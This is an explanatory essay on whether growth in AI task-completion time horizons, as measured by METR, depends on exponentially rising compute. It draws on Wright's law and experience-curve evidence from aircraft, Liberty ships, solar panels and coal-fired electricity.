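# Does AI capability growth require exponentially rising research and compute inputs?

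## What are time horizons, inputs and experience curves?

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured as the working time a skilled person needs. METR, a non-profit research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) applied it to leading models from 2019 to 2025 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, while its o3, from 2025, reached about 110 minutes, some 3,300 times longer.

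The computation ("compute") that developers used to train the most impressive language models also grew quickly, rising at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2's release and 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reconstructs the compute that OpenAI used for all its research and development from 2018 to 2025. That compute grew roughly exponentially, at nearly the same rate as the horizons of OpenAI's models.

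If the growth in task length depends on the growth in resources, steady progress needs inputs that keep multiplying, and a slowdown in spending or chip supply would slow AI as well. We can't tell from the two histories alone whether it does, because any two quantities that grow steadily over the same years will correlate, whether or not they are connected. Economists and engineers met much the same problem with aircraft and computer chips, where costs fell as production rose. Their experience curves are now one of the main tools people apply to AI.

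Kwa and colleagues noted that growth may have been faster since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes rapid improvement in the abilities that matter for AI research. Whitfill and colleagues, however, set out to explain the seven-month figure for 2019–2025.

### How METR measures a time horizon

AI researchers usually track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Models do badly on a new benchmark, improve for a year or two, and then score near the maximum, after which the benchmark can measure little further progress. METR paper co-author David Rein said in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that the team wanted a single vertical axis that would cover many years. The time humans take to complete a task provides one, because it puts a three-second question and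 an eight-hour project on the same scale.

The 2025 study used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is identifying which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. At the long end, speeding up a financial backtesting program by writing custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours.

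METR timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, as they attempted the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. METR estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable timings. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, using software that let it run commands on a computer, and METR scored each attempt as a pass or a failure.

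Success rates fall as tasks get longer. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure picks the *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

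An imaginary model with *h* = 60 minutes and β = 1 succeeds half the time on a 60-minute task, because *t*/*h* is 1 and the formula gives 1/2. On a 15-minute task, *t*/*h* is 1/4 and the chance of success is 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80%. On a four-hour task, it is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The model's 50% time horizon is therefore one hour, and its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes. With a shallower curve, say β = 0.8, the 80% horizon would drop to about 11 minutes and the 50% horizon would stay the same. Among real models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The doubling times for the two horizons were almost the same, at 204 and 207 days, so the choice of success rate makes little difference to the growth rate.

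A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often mistake it for the length of time an AI can run by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

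The human times used to measure horizons also come from people who are new to the work. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer on a few real issues from one of METR's own software projects than the staff who maintained the code. Horizons vary even more with the subject matter. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an AI to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

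Daniel Filan, the AXRP host, raised the more basic objection that the time a task takes humans doesn't reflect how rare the required knowledge is. Someone who knows how to solve a simple differential equation may need no more time for it than most people need to multiply two two-digit numbers by hand, yet the equation seems harder. Rein agreed, and said that METR wants to factor out expertise to get closer to something like the number of actions a task requires. That seems a fair aim for a measure of agents, but other measures of capability could grow at a different rate from the time horizon.

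Time-horizon estimates for any single model are not very precise. METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from one hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The choice of curve adds further uncertainty. In a March post on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

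The growth rate is more certain, with an estimated doubling time of 207 days and a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. A task set that is too easy would raise every model's horizon together and leave the slope of the trend mostly unchanged. The slope also matters most for forecasts. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 to the date when AI would complete tasks that take a person a month. Halving the starting horizon delayed that date by 0.6 years, whereas doubling the doubling time delayed it by 4.8 years. However, most of the longest tasks have estimated lengths rather than human timings, so a consistent error in those estimates would distort the slope of the recent part of the trend.

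### What counts as an input

An input is anything a developer uses to make a better model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists coding agents (AI systems that write and run software), data, human labour and compute. Coding agents are a fairly new input, and they complicate the analysis because they are a product of past research that is now used to do further research.

AI developers use compute to train models, run experiments and serve customers. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Experimental compute is what a developer uses for research runs, such as testing a new training method on a small model before using it on a large one. Whitfill and colleagues leave the compute for serving customers out of their research total.

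Developers spend money on all of these, and it is easy to confuse the amount they spend with the amount they get. Compute and spending grow at different rates because chips improve. If a developer's budget doubles in a year and each dollar buys 30% more operations by the end of it, the developer ends the year with 2.6 times the compute. With a flat budget, it would still have 1.3 times as much. A claim that progress needs exponentially growing compute is therefore weaker than a claim that it needs exponentially growing spending.

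The conversion from dollars to operations is also rough in practice. Whitfill and colleagues started with OpenAI's tax filings and spending data compiled by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs. They then had to guess which chips OpenAI used, at what prices, and how fully it used them.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the operations, effective compute doubles even though the developer bought no chips. If training compute grows fourfold while algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold. Some of the improvement between GPT-2 and o3 came from better methods, which complicates simple comparisons of time horizons with hardware. But researchers need compute for experiments to find those methods, so the efficiency gain may itself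 depend on inputs.

### Growth rates, power laws and elasticity

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. A doubling time of 207 days means growth by a factor of about 3.4 a year. On a logarithmic scale, each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor (1, 10, 100). Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this scale, which is why charts of time horizons and compute nearly always use it.

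A power law relates two quantities without reference to time. It has the form *Y* = *k* × *X*^γ, so multiplying *X* by a fixed factor always multiplies *Y* by another fixed factor. The exponent γ is the elasticity, roughly the percentage change in *Y* for a one percent change in *X*. A hundred times as much compute gives a horizon a hundred times as long if the elasticity is 1, and ten times as long if it is 0.5. When both axes are logarithmic, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the elasticity.

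Under a power law, the growth rate of *Y* equals the elasticity times the growth rate of *X*. If compute doubles every seven months and the elasticity is 0.5, the horizon doubles every 14 months. If compute growth then halves, so does horizon growth.

Discussions of AI progress often run together three relations that have very different consequences:

- **Exponential in time.** The horizon doubles every so many months. This is a description of a trend, with no input in it, and by itself it gives no reason to expect either a slowdown or a continuation if inputs change.
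- **Power law in inputs.** Each doubling of the input multiplies the horizon by the same factor.
- **Logarithmic in inputs.** Each doubling of the input adds the same amount to the horizon, say half an hour.

The table compares a power law with a logarithmic relation for an imaginary model that starts with a one-hour horizon.

| Compute, relative to the start | Horizon under a power law (elasticity 0.5) | Horizon under a logarithmic relation |
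|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 4 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 16 | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| 64 | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 256 | 16 hours | 5 hours |

The columns agree for the first two rows, so a short run of data cannot distinguish the two relationships. If compute quadruples every year, each row represents a year. Under the power law, the horizon then doubles every year, which is exponential growth in time. Under the logarithmic relationship, it gains an hour every year. To double the horizon every year under the logarithmic relationship, a developer would need 4 times the compute for the first doubling, 16 times for the next, then 256 times, then 65,536 times, which is much faster than exponential growth.

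Part of the confusion comes from the vertical axis. When performance rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the relation is logarithmic if the axis shows hours, but a power law, which is far more favourable, if it shows the logarithm of hours.

Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon and compute both grew exponentially. This is consistent with a power law relating the two, but equally consistent with the horizon growing for other reasons while compute happened to rise. These explanations give the same forecast as long as compute keeps growing at its old rate, and differ only if that rate changes.

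### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Paul Wright, an engineer at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published a pattern in the cost of building aeroplanes. Each time the total number built doubled, the labour needed for the next one fell by about 20%. An experience curve is a plot of this kind, with unit cost against the total number of units ever made, and Wright's law is the hypothesis that the curve is a power law:

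*C*(*x*) = *C*₁ × *x*^(−*b*)

*C*₁ is the cost of the first unit and *C*(*x*) is the cost of the *x*th unit. The learning rate, which is the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles, equals 1 − 2^(−*b*). Wright's 20% corresponds to a *b* of about 0.32. Estimates for many other industries lie between 10% and 25%.

If the hundredth aeroplane takes 1,000 hours of labour, a 20% learning rate means that the 200th takes 800, the 400th takes 640 and the 800th takes 512. The first reduction requires 100 more aeroplanes, the second 200 and the third 400. Each 20% reduction therefore requires twice as many additional aeroplanes as the one before, but if production grows exponentially, the reductions arrive at regular intervals.

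The law appeals to people who study AI because it links gains to cumulative production in manufacturing, and they see regular gains in a field whose inputs have been multiplying. If they substitute cumulative compute or research for cumulative production, and task length for cost, they can use the law to estimate how much input the next doubling of the time horizon needs.

The substitution is loose, though. A factory makes the same product many times and gets better at it, whereas an AI developer trains a small number of models, each different from the last. A time horizon is a capability and has no unit cost. Much of the extra compute also goes into making a bigger model, which is more like building a larger aeroplane than building another of the same one.

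## How does an experience curve turn growing production into steady improvement?

An experience curve relates cost to cumulative production, not to time. Costs fall by a steady percentage each year only if cumulative production also grows by a steady percentage each year. When that growth slows, costs fall more slowly, even if the curve hasn't changed.

### What Wright plotted

Wright's 1936 paper used very little data, covering one series of fewer than 150 aeroplanes and another of fewer than 40, as Mishina notes in *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of a wartime bomber factory. Wright plotted cost, or one of its components, against an aeroplane's place in the production sequence. The points fell along a curve on ordinary axes and a straight line on logarithmic ones.

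Wright thought costs fell because workers became more proficient, design changes interrupted them less often, set-up time was spread over more aircraft, and better tooling let less skilled people do the work. Mishina points out that Adam Smith had given nearly the same reasons for the productivity of a pin factory. But Smith was explaining the benefits of making many pins a day, not of having made many in the past. Wright may not have cared about the difference. Factories built so few aircraft that monthly output would have been hard to measure, so it was more practical to use each aircraft's sequence number.

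Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, says that Wright was also careful not to call his result a learning curve. The Boston Consulting Group coined the name "experience curve" in 1966. Henderson explains in *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)* that the firm wanted to distinguish the behaviour of overall costs from the familiar fall in labour hours on repetitive tasks.

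Two versions of the law are in use. One applies the constant percentage to the average cost of all units so far, and *Cumulative Average Formulation*, cost-estimating guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, traces it to Wright. If the first 10 units cost $100 on average and the learning rate is 10%, the first 20 average $90 and the first 40 average $81. The choice of version makes little difference to the slope. If the average cost of *x* units is *A* × *x*^(−*b*), their total cost is *A* × *x*^(1−*b*), and one more unit adds about (1 − *b*) × *A* × *x*^(−*b*). With *b* = 0.32, the latest unit costs about 68% of the average, and both fall by 20% with each doubling of production.

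Learning rates differ widely between products. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey in which the vast majority of rates were between 5% and 40%. Minerals and fossil fuels mostly have rates near zero, so a product doesn't get cheaper just because people make a lot of it.

### From units to years

In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out how Wright's law connects to a trend over time. Wright's law gives cost as *C* = *C*₁ × *x*^(−*b*), where *x* is cumulative production. If cumulative production grows exponentially from a starting level *x*₀, then after *t* years it is:

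*x* = *x*₀ × e^(*gt*)

Here *g* is the continuous growth rate. Putting the expression for *x* into Wright's law gives:

*C* = *C*₁ × *x*₀^(−*b*) × e^(−*bgt*)

Everything before the last term is constant and equals the starting cost, so cost falls exponentially at the rate *m* = *b* × *g*. Moore's law usually refers to the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) uses the name for any exponential fall in cost with time, such as this one.

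Conversely, if cost falls exponentially at rate *m* while cumulative production grows exponentially at rate *g*, then cost follows a power law in cumulative production with exponent *m*/*g*. This is true even if the growth in production didn't cause the fall in cost.

Solar panels are the best-known modern example. Many studies estimate their learning rate at about 20%, so *b* is about 0.32, as it was for Wright's aircraft. Growth of 40% a year means *g* ≈ 0.336, because e^0.336 is 1.4. *m* is 0.32 × 0.336, or about 0.108, so cost falls by about 10% a year. With 20% growth, *g* is about 0.182 and cost falls by about 6% a year.

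To halve the cost at this learning rate, manufacturers need to raise cumulative production about 8.6-fold. The table shows how long that takes. The last row starts from the world's solar capacity at the end of 2025, which was about 3,000 gigawatts according to IEA-PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (2026). It assumes that the world keeps installing 700 gigawatts a year, roughly the 2025 figure, and uses installed capacity to approximate cumulative production.

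| Path of production | Yearly fall in cost | Years until cost halves |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative total grows 40% a year | 10% | 6 |
| Cumulative total grows 20% a year | 6% | 12 |
| Cumulative total grows 10% a year | 3% | 23 |
| Annual output stays flat | 6–7% in the first year, 2% after a decade | 33 |

If annual output stays flat, cost keeps falling, but each doubling of cumulative production takes twice as long as the one before. At 700 gigawatts a year, the first doubling takes a little over four years, the next nearly nine, and the one after that 17.

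The solar industry may be about to go through something like this. Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the world to install 547 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2026, down from 634 in 2025. That would be the first fall in more than a decade, caused mainly by a change in how Chinese solar producers sell their power. The IEA expects annual installations to recover only to 632 gigawatts by 2030, about the same as in 2025.

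If annual installations rise evenly from 547 to 632 gigawatts, total capacity will roughly double between the end of 2025 and the end of 2030. A 20% learning rate then implies a 20% fall in cost over those five years. Capacity had previously tripled in four years, which implies a 30% fall. The industry association SolarPower Europe is more optimistic, forecasting 864 gigawatts a year by 2030 and 6.6 terawatts in total, according to RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established*. Its forecast implies a fall of only about 22%, because so much capacity already exists that even a large difference in annual output has little effect on cost over a few years.

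### How analysts fit the curve

Hirschmann (1964) pointed out that an experience curve is easier to draw and use for prediction on logarithmic axes, where it is straight. The line's slope is −*b*, so researchers usually estimate *b* by taking logarithms of cost and cumulative production and fitting a line by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the points.

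Mishina did this for the B-17 bomber. Boeing's Seattle factory and its subcontractors used about 142,800 hours of direct labour per airframe delivered in September 1941 and about 15,300 per airframe delivered in August 1944. A line through 40 months of data has a *b* of 0.472, or a learning rate of 28%, and accounts for about 92% of the variation.

The slope estimate is less precise than it looks because the errors aren't independent. A month in which labour was above the line tended to follow another such month, but ordinary least squares treats every month as separate evidence. Mishina argues that the estimate is also biased.

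The data are often rough as well. Aircraft makers usually kept records by production batch rather than by aeroplane. *A Note on the Measurement of Cost/Quantity Relationships in the Aircraft Industry* (Gallant, 1968) describes the usual workaround of plotting a batch's mean cost against a number near the middle of its serial range. For many other products, analysts have only prices. If a company cuts its profit margin to win customers, the price falls faster than the cost, and the product appears to have a higher learning rate than it really has.

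An alternative is to fit yearly changes instead of levels. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, use this equation:

change in log cost = −*b* × (change in log cumulative production) + noise

To estimate *b*, they multiply each year's fall in log cost by that year's rise in log production, add the results, and divide by the sum of the squared rises in log production. Suppose log production rises by 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 in three years, while log cost falls by 0.12, 0.06 and 0.06. The products add up to 0.066 and the squares to 0.22, so *b* is 0.30 and the learning rate is about 19%.

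If a shortage of raw materials raises costs, the levels method assumes that costs will soon return to the old trend line. Under the changes method, costs resume their decline from the new, higher level, so the shock shifts the whole future path. This makes the changes method's long-range forecasts more uncertain, which is probably realistic.

Lafond and colleagues switched from levels to yearly changes because, in about half of their technologies, the levels method showed a standard warning sign of spurious regression, in which two unrelated series appear connected because both have a trend. They acknowledge that using yearly changes isn't a good fix when production grows very smoothly, because the regression then has little year-to-year variation to use.

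Part of each year's shock also carries over into the following year's change in cost. Lafond and colleagues set this share at 0.19 for every technology because most of their series were too short to support a separate estimate for each one. The figure is the average of their individual estimates after they removed nine extreme ones.

Production records also rarely start with the first unit. If an analyst counts production only from the first year of data, cumulative production seems to double much faster in the early years than it really did. Lafond and colleagues assumed that output had always grown at the rate seen in the data, so they could estimate earlier production by dividing the first year's output by the growth rate. Under this assumption, a factory that made 100 units in the first recorded year would already have made 400 if output grew 25% a year, or 2,000 if it grew 5%.

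The correction is largest for products whose production grows slowly, and it can produce strange results. Milk (for which the data record performance instead of cost) has an exponent of 2.59 in their dataset, which implies a learning rate of 83%. But cumulative milk production grows only about 0.7% a year, so it takes roughly a century to double. Solar panels have an exponent of 0.38 and a learning rate of 23%, which is close to other estimates. Learning rates from different studies aren't always comparable, and a high one doesn't necessarily mean fast progress.

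### How well the curves have forecast

A curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly. Researchers test for this by hindcasting, in which they fit the curve using only the data available by some past year, then compare its forecasts for later years with what happened.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran the first large comparison of this kind. They collected between 10 and 39 years of annual cost and production data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy technologies and beer. They then tested six formulas:

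- Moore's law, in which cost depends on time.
- Wright's law, in which cost depends on cumulative production.
- Wright's law with a one-year delay.
- Goddard's law, in which cost depends on annual production, so that only the scale of current output matters.
- A combination of annual and cumulative production, from Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen.
- A combination of time and cumulative production, from the economist William Nordhaus.

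Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse over short periods, while the Sinclair combination and, to a lesser extent, Moore's law did worse over long ones. These gaps were small. Forecast errors differed about ten times more between technologies than between formulas, so accuracy depended more on which technology was being forecast than on which law was used.

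To measure the errors, Nagy and colleagues took the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between actual and forecast cost and ignored its sign. Across 37,745 data points, the square root of this error started between 0.16 and 0.19 and grew by about 0.025 for each year ahead. With a starting value of 0.17, a typical forecast is wrong by about 9% after one year, 50% after ten years and a factor of 2.8 after twenty. That is accurate enough to tell a fast-improving technology from a stagnant one, but not to predict a price a decade in advance.

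The Nordhaus formula, which is meant to measure the effects of time and production separately, fitted past data well. But its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. This suggests that the data contain too little information to separate the two effects.

Lafond and colleagues wanted to know how large the errors should be if Wright's law were true. They used 51 technologies, most of them from the same source as the earlier study, and fitted each curve to just six years of data, which gives five yearly changes. They then forecast up to 20 years ahead. If production grows steadily and shocks don't spill over between years, the expected squared error is:

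σ² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

Here σ is the size of a typical year's shock to log cost, *τ* is the number of years ahead, and *m* is now the number of yearly changes used in the fit. The *τ* in the brackets comes from new shocks, which accumulate year by year. The *τ*²/*m* comes from error in the estimated slope, which has a larger effect the further the forecaster extends the line. With *m* = 5, the two terms are equal five years ahead, and after that the slope term is larger.

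In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) had already applied the same approach to Moore's law, using data on 53 technologies. They divided each forecast error by its expected size, which put very different products on a common scale and let them test the theory on all of them at once. Lafond and colleagues found that the errors from Wright's law were also about as large as the theory implied, once they allowed for shocks that carry over from one period to the next.

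Even if an experience curve is correct, its forecasts can have wide errors. For solar panels, σ is 0.145 and the curve is fitted to 40 yearly changes. If cumulative production keeps growing at its historical rate of about 37% a year, the central forecast is a 70% fall in prices over ten years. With a version of the error formula that allows for spillover, the 95% range is a fall of about 3% to about 91%.

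Wright's law also had an advantage in this test, because Lafond and colleagues made its forecasts using actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would have to guess. It still did only slightly better than Moore's law, and where one made a large error, the other usually did too.

The sample probably makes both laws look more accurate than they are for technologies in general. The data came largely from published experience curves, which researchers are more likely to draw for products that got cheaper. Lafond and colleagues also included only technologies that had improved significantly and whose production was growing. The tests therefore show how predictable progress is among technologies that improve, but are much less informative about whether a new technology will improve.

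Forecasts can also err in the same direction across a whole sector. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a 2024 review of trend extrapolation, describes a test that compared expert judgement with formulas based on Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. All of the methods tended to forecast slower cost reductions than occurred.

### Why the data can't say what drives cost

The two laws perform alike because they are nearly equivalent in most of the data. If cumulative production grows by the same percentage every year, multiplying that growth by *b* gives a constant yearly improvement, which a regression can't separate from a constant improvement unrelated to production. Nagy and colleagues checked this by estimating *b* directly for each of the 62 technologies and comparing it with Sahal's ratio, the rate of cost decline divided by the growth rate of production. The two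 figures matched closely.

Cumulative production grows more steadily than yearly production because a running total smooths out booms and slumps. For PVC plastic, the growth rate of yearly production typically varied by about 14 percentage points around its average, while the growth rate of cumulative production varied by only about 2. Lafond and colleagues show that Wright's law can be estimated more precisely when cumulative production grows unevenly, which it rarely does.

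Suppose cumulative production has grown by 40% a year and cost has fallen by 10% a year. Experience could explain all of the fall, half of it or none. All three explanations fit the past equally well, but they lead to different cost forecasts if production growth changes.

| What explains the past fall in cost | Yearly fall if growth stays at 40% | Yearly fall if growth drops to 20% | Yearly fall if production stops |
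|---|---|---|---|
| Experience alone | 10% | 6% | 0% |
| Half experience, half time | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| Time alone | 10% | 10% | 10% |

"Time" here stands for anything that would have happened anyway, such as scientific advances or better components from other industries. It could also include research spending. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) notes that simple experience curves leave out research, which other studies have found important.

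Falling costs can also raise production, because cheaper products tend to sell more, whatever made them cheaper. If each 1% fall in price raises annual sales by about 3.1%, and price falls at a steady rate, production will grow 3.1 times as fast as price falls. Sahal's ratio is then 1/3.1, or 0.32. The data would fit an experience curve with a 20% learning rate perfectly, even if the industry had learned nothing from production.

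It is equally hard to tell whether costs fall because a factory has gained experience or because it has grown, since annual and cumulative output grow at the same rate when growth is exponential. The B-17 data offer a hint that scale mattered. When Boeing cut production towards the end of the war, labour per airframe rose from 15,300 hours in August 1944 to 21,400 in December, even though the factory's cumulative experience was still growing. However, the factory was also switching to a different bomber, which may have disrupted the work.

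A government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels needs to know whether production is a cause of falling costs, because otherwise buying more panels won't make future ones cheaper. Whether compute causes AI progress matters for the same reason. OpenAI's research compute and the time horizons of its models grew at nearly the same rate, so Sahal's ratio gives an elasticity close to 1, but it would give the same result whether compute produced all of the improvement or none of it.

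To tell Wright's law from Moore's law, researchers need cases where production stopped growing smoothly. For example, Nagy and colleagues noted that a sudden acceleration in solar production should make prices fall faster under Wright's law but not under Moore's. Their database had too few such cases to settle the question. Wartime production offers some. According to work that Singh and colleagues cite, experience and a time trend contributed about equally to falling costs in wartime production.

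The slowdown in solar is a natural experiment of this kind, but the results will take years to become clear. The IEA forecasts that cumulative capacity will double by the end of 2030, so Wright's law with solar's exponent of 0.38 implies a 23% fall in panel prices from 2025. Moore's law, extended at the historical rate, implies a 45% fall. The two predicted prices differ by a factor of 1.4. Ordinary price shocks over five years have a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of about 1.5, so chance alone could easily put 2030 prices near either forecast.

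## Does production cause the improvement, and where have experience curves stopped holding?

An experience curve can fit well if production lowers costs, if falling prices attract more buyers, or if outside progress cuts costs while production happens to grow. All three probably occur in most industries, so the practical question is how much of the improvement would disappear if production stopped growing.

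### How outside progress inflates the learning rate

Nordhaus (2011), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, worked out how far the measured slope can be from the true one. His model has two equations:

*p* = *h* + *b* × *g*

*g* = *z* + *ε* × *p*

The first describes costs. They fall at a yearly rate *p*, partly because of outside progress (*h*) and partly because experience grows at rate *g* and has a true exponent *b*. The second describes demand. Sales grow at rate *z* even when prices are flat, and each 1% fall in price adds another *ε* percent. Nordhaus assumes that prices follow costs and that everything grows exponentially, so output and cumulative output grow at the same rate. Solving the two equations together gives:

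*p* = (*h* + *bz*) / (1 − *εb*)

*g* = (*z* + *εh*) / (1 − *εb*)

An analyst who fits an ordinary experience curve measures the ratio of the two rates:

β = *p*/*g* = (*h* + *bz*) / (*z* + *εh*)

Suppose demand grows 4% a year at constant prices, *ε* is 1, and outside progress cuts costs by 1% a year. If the industry learns nothing from production, *b* is zero but β is 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, so the analyst would report a learning rate of 13% when the true rate is zero. If *b* is 0.25, β is 0.4, and the analyst would report a learning rate of 24% when the true rate is 16%.

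The error equals *h*(1 − *εb*)/(*z* + *εh*), so it is positive whenever *εb* is below 1 and zero if there is no outside progress (*h*). Adding a time trend to capture *h* seldom solves the problem, because experience usually grows too smoothly to be separated from the trend. The demand response makes the problem worse, because when costs fall for an unrelated reason, sales rise too, and part of the fall is wrongly attributed to experience.

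Nordhaus tested this on US business productivity from 1948 to 2007. The estimated exponent was 0.28 with experience alone and 2.15 once he added a time trend. The second figure implies an implausible learning rate of 77%. He then fitted curves to 34 industries. Without a time trend, only four had exponents between 0 and 0.5, the range he considered plausible. The estimates with and without the trend were essentially uncorrelated, with a coefficient of 0.009.

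These errors can be expensive because the choice of technologies in energy models often depends partly on their expected learning. An inflated learning rate makes early investment in a technology look more worthwhile than it is.

Simple experience curves also count any savings from research as savings from production, as *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) points out. Analysts mostly use them anyway, because they rarely have the data to include research separately.

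### What wartime production showed

The Second World War was close to the experiment that Nordhaus's critique calls for. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used it to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. US defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and battlefield needs drove the orders much more than prices did. The government's criteria for placing contracts included price in 1940, but by March 1942 price had been dropped and speed of delivery came first.

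Military production also rose, levelled off and fell within a few years, so experience didn't build up at a steady rate over time. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached about 400 a month by September. Output dropped sharply by the following spring and never returned to its peak, yet the labour needed for each car kept falling. Wright's law predicts this because total production was still rising. If only the current scale of production mattered, labour per car should have gone up.

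Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three datasets. The most detailed has 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit, 124 of them for aircraft and the rest for ships and Ford products. The second has costs at two dates for 523 military products, taken partly from a formerly classified handbook in the US National Archives. The third contains ten price indices for War Department contracts.

For the second and third datasets, the researchers also had to estimate how much of each product the country had made before the war. For example, they assumed that prior experience with each aircraft model equaled 20% of its wartime output, because American factories built about 300,000 planes during the war and 60,000 before it.

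They then regressed the change in log cost on the change in log experience, with and without a constant monthly trend to capture outside progress. The table shows their exponents as learning rates.

| Data | Learning rate with no time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the fall due to the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

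Averaged over the three, experience and the trend contributed about equally. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the published version of the study, reaches the same conclusion. Leaving out the trend raised the learning rate in every dataset, and nearly doubled it in two of them, so Nordhaus was right about the direction of the bias, though experience still mattered. Monthly output made almost no difference once the regression included experience and time. The pattern Mishina found at the B-17 factory, where productivity stopped growing when Boeing scaled production down, did not hold across these products.

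The evidence is weaker for some products. When each contract-price series gets its own time trend, the effect of experience disappears, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out the original figure. Different assumptions about pre-war production could raise the trend's share to about 70%. The study also has no product-level data on research, so the estimated effect of experience includes the effects of anything else that grew along with experience.

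The half-and-half split also depends on how fast production grew, so we can't assume it holds in other industries. Wartime production grew extremely fast, with experience in the contract data rising by 3.5% a month, or about 50% a year. If experience had risen by only 10% a year, with the same exponent and trend, it would have accounted for about a sixth of the fall in prices.

### What counts as learning

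Even a real effect of experience can have several causes. Between 1941 and 1945, US shipyards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, which were cargo vessels of a standard design, and the labour needed for each ship fell sharply. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the fall to learning by workers and organisations, and the ships became a textbook example of such learning.

Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives records of the yards' investment in equipment. The yards added machinery throughout the programme, so workers' equipment improved as they gained experience. Allowing for this made the estimated learning much smaller. Thompson also found that the yards achieved part of the productivity gain by letting quality slip, so the fall in hours per ship overstates how much cheaper it became to build a ship of the same quality.

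Management mattered too. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite a 1945 study of wartime shipbuilding in which the rate of improvement varied more between yards than between types of ship in the same yard. They also describe research on the chemical industry by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, in which costs followed experience most closely for products with their own research projects. One explanation is that companies do more research on products they make in large quantities, because the same saving per unit is worth more in total. Production would then lower costs only by leading companies to do more research.

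Funk and Magee found that some technologies improved significantly before they were sold, when there was little production to learn from. I think this is fairly strong evidence that production is not always the main cause of improvement.

### Floors under the cost

Wright's law sets no lower limit on cost, but most products contain something that doesn't get cheaper. Coal-fired electricity is a well-documented example. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* tracks its cost in the United States over more than a century. In 2006 dollars, the cost of a kilowatt-hour from a new plant fell from about 30 cents in 1902 to 3 cents in 1970, then rose to nearly 5 cents by 2006.

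Improvements in thermal efficiency (the share of the coal's energy that a plant turns into electricity) account for 55% of the fall up to 1970. The earliest plants were less than 3% efficient. The US average reached 32–34% around 1960 and then stayed there. Typical modern designs have a theoretical limit of about 46%, so another tenfold gain is physically impossible. Even an increase from 33% to 43% would cut fuel costs by only 23%.

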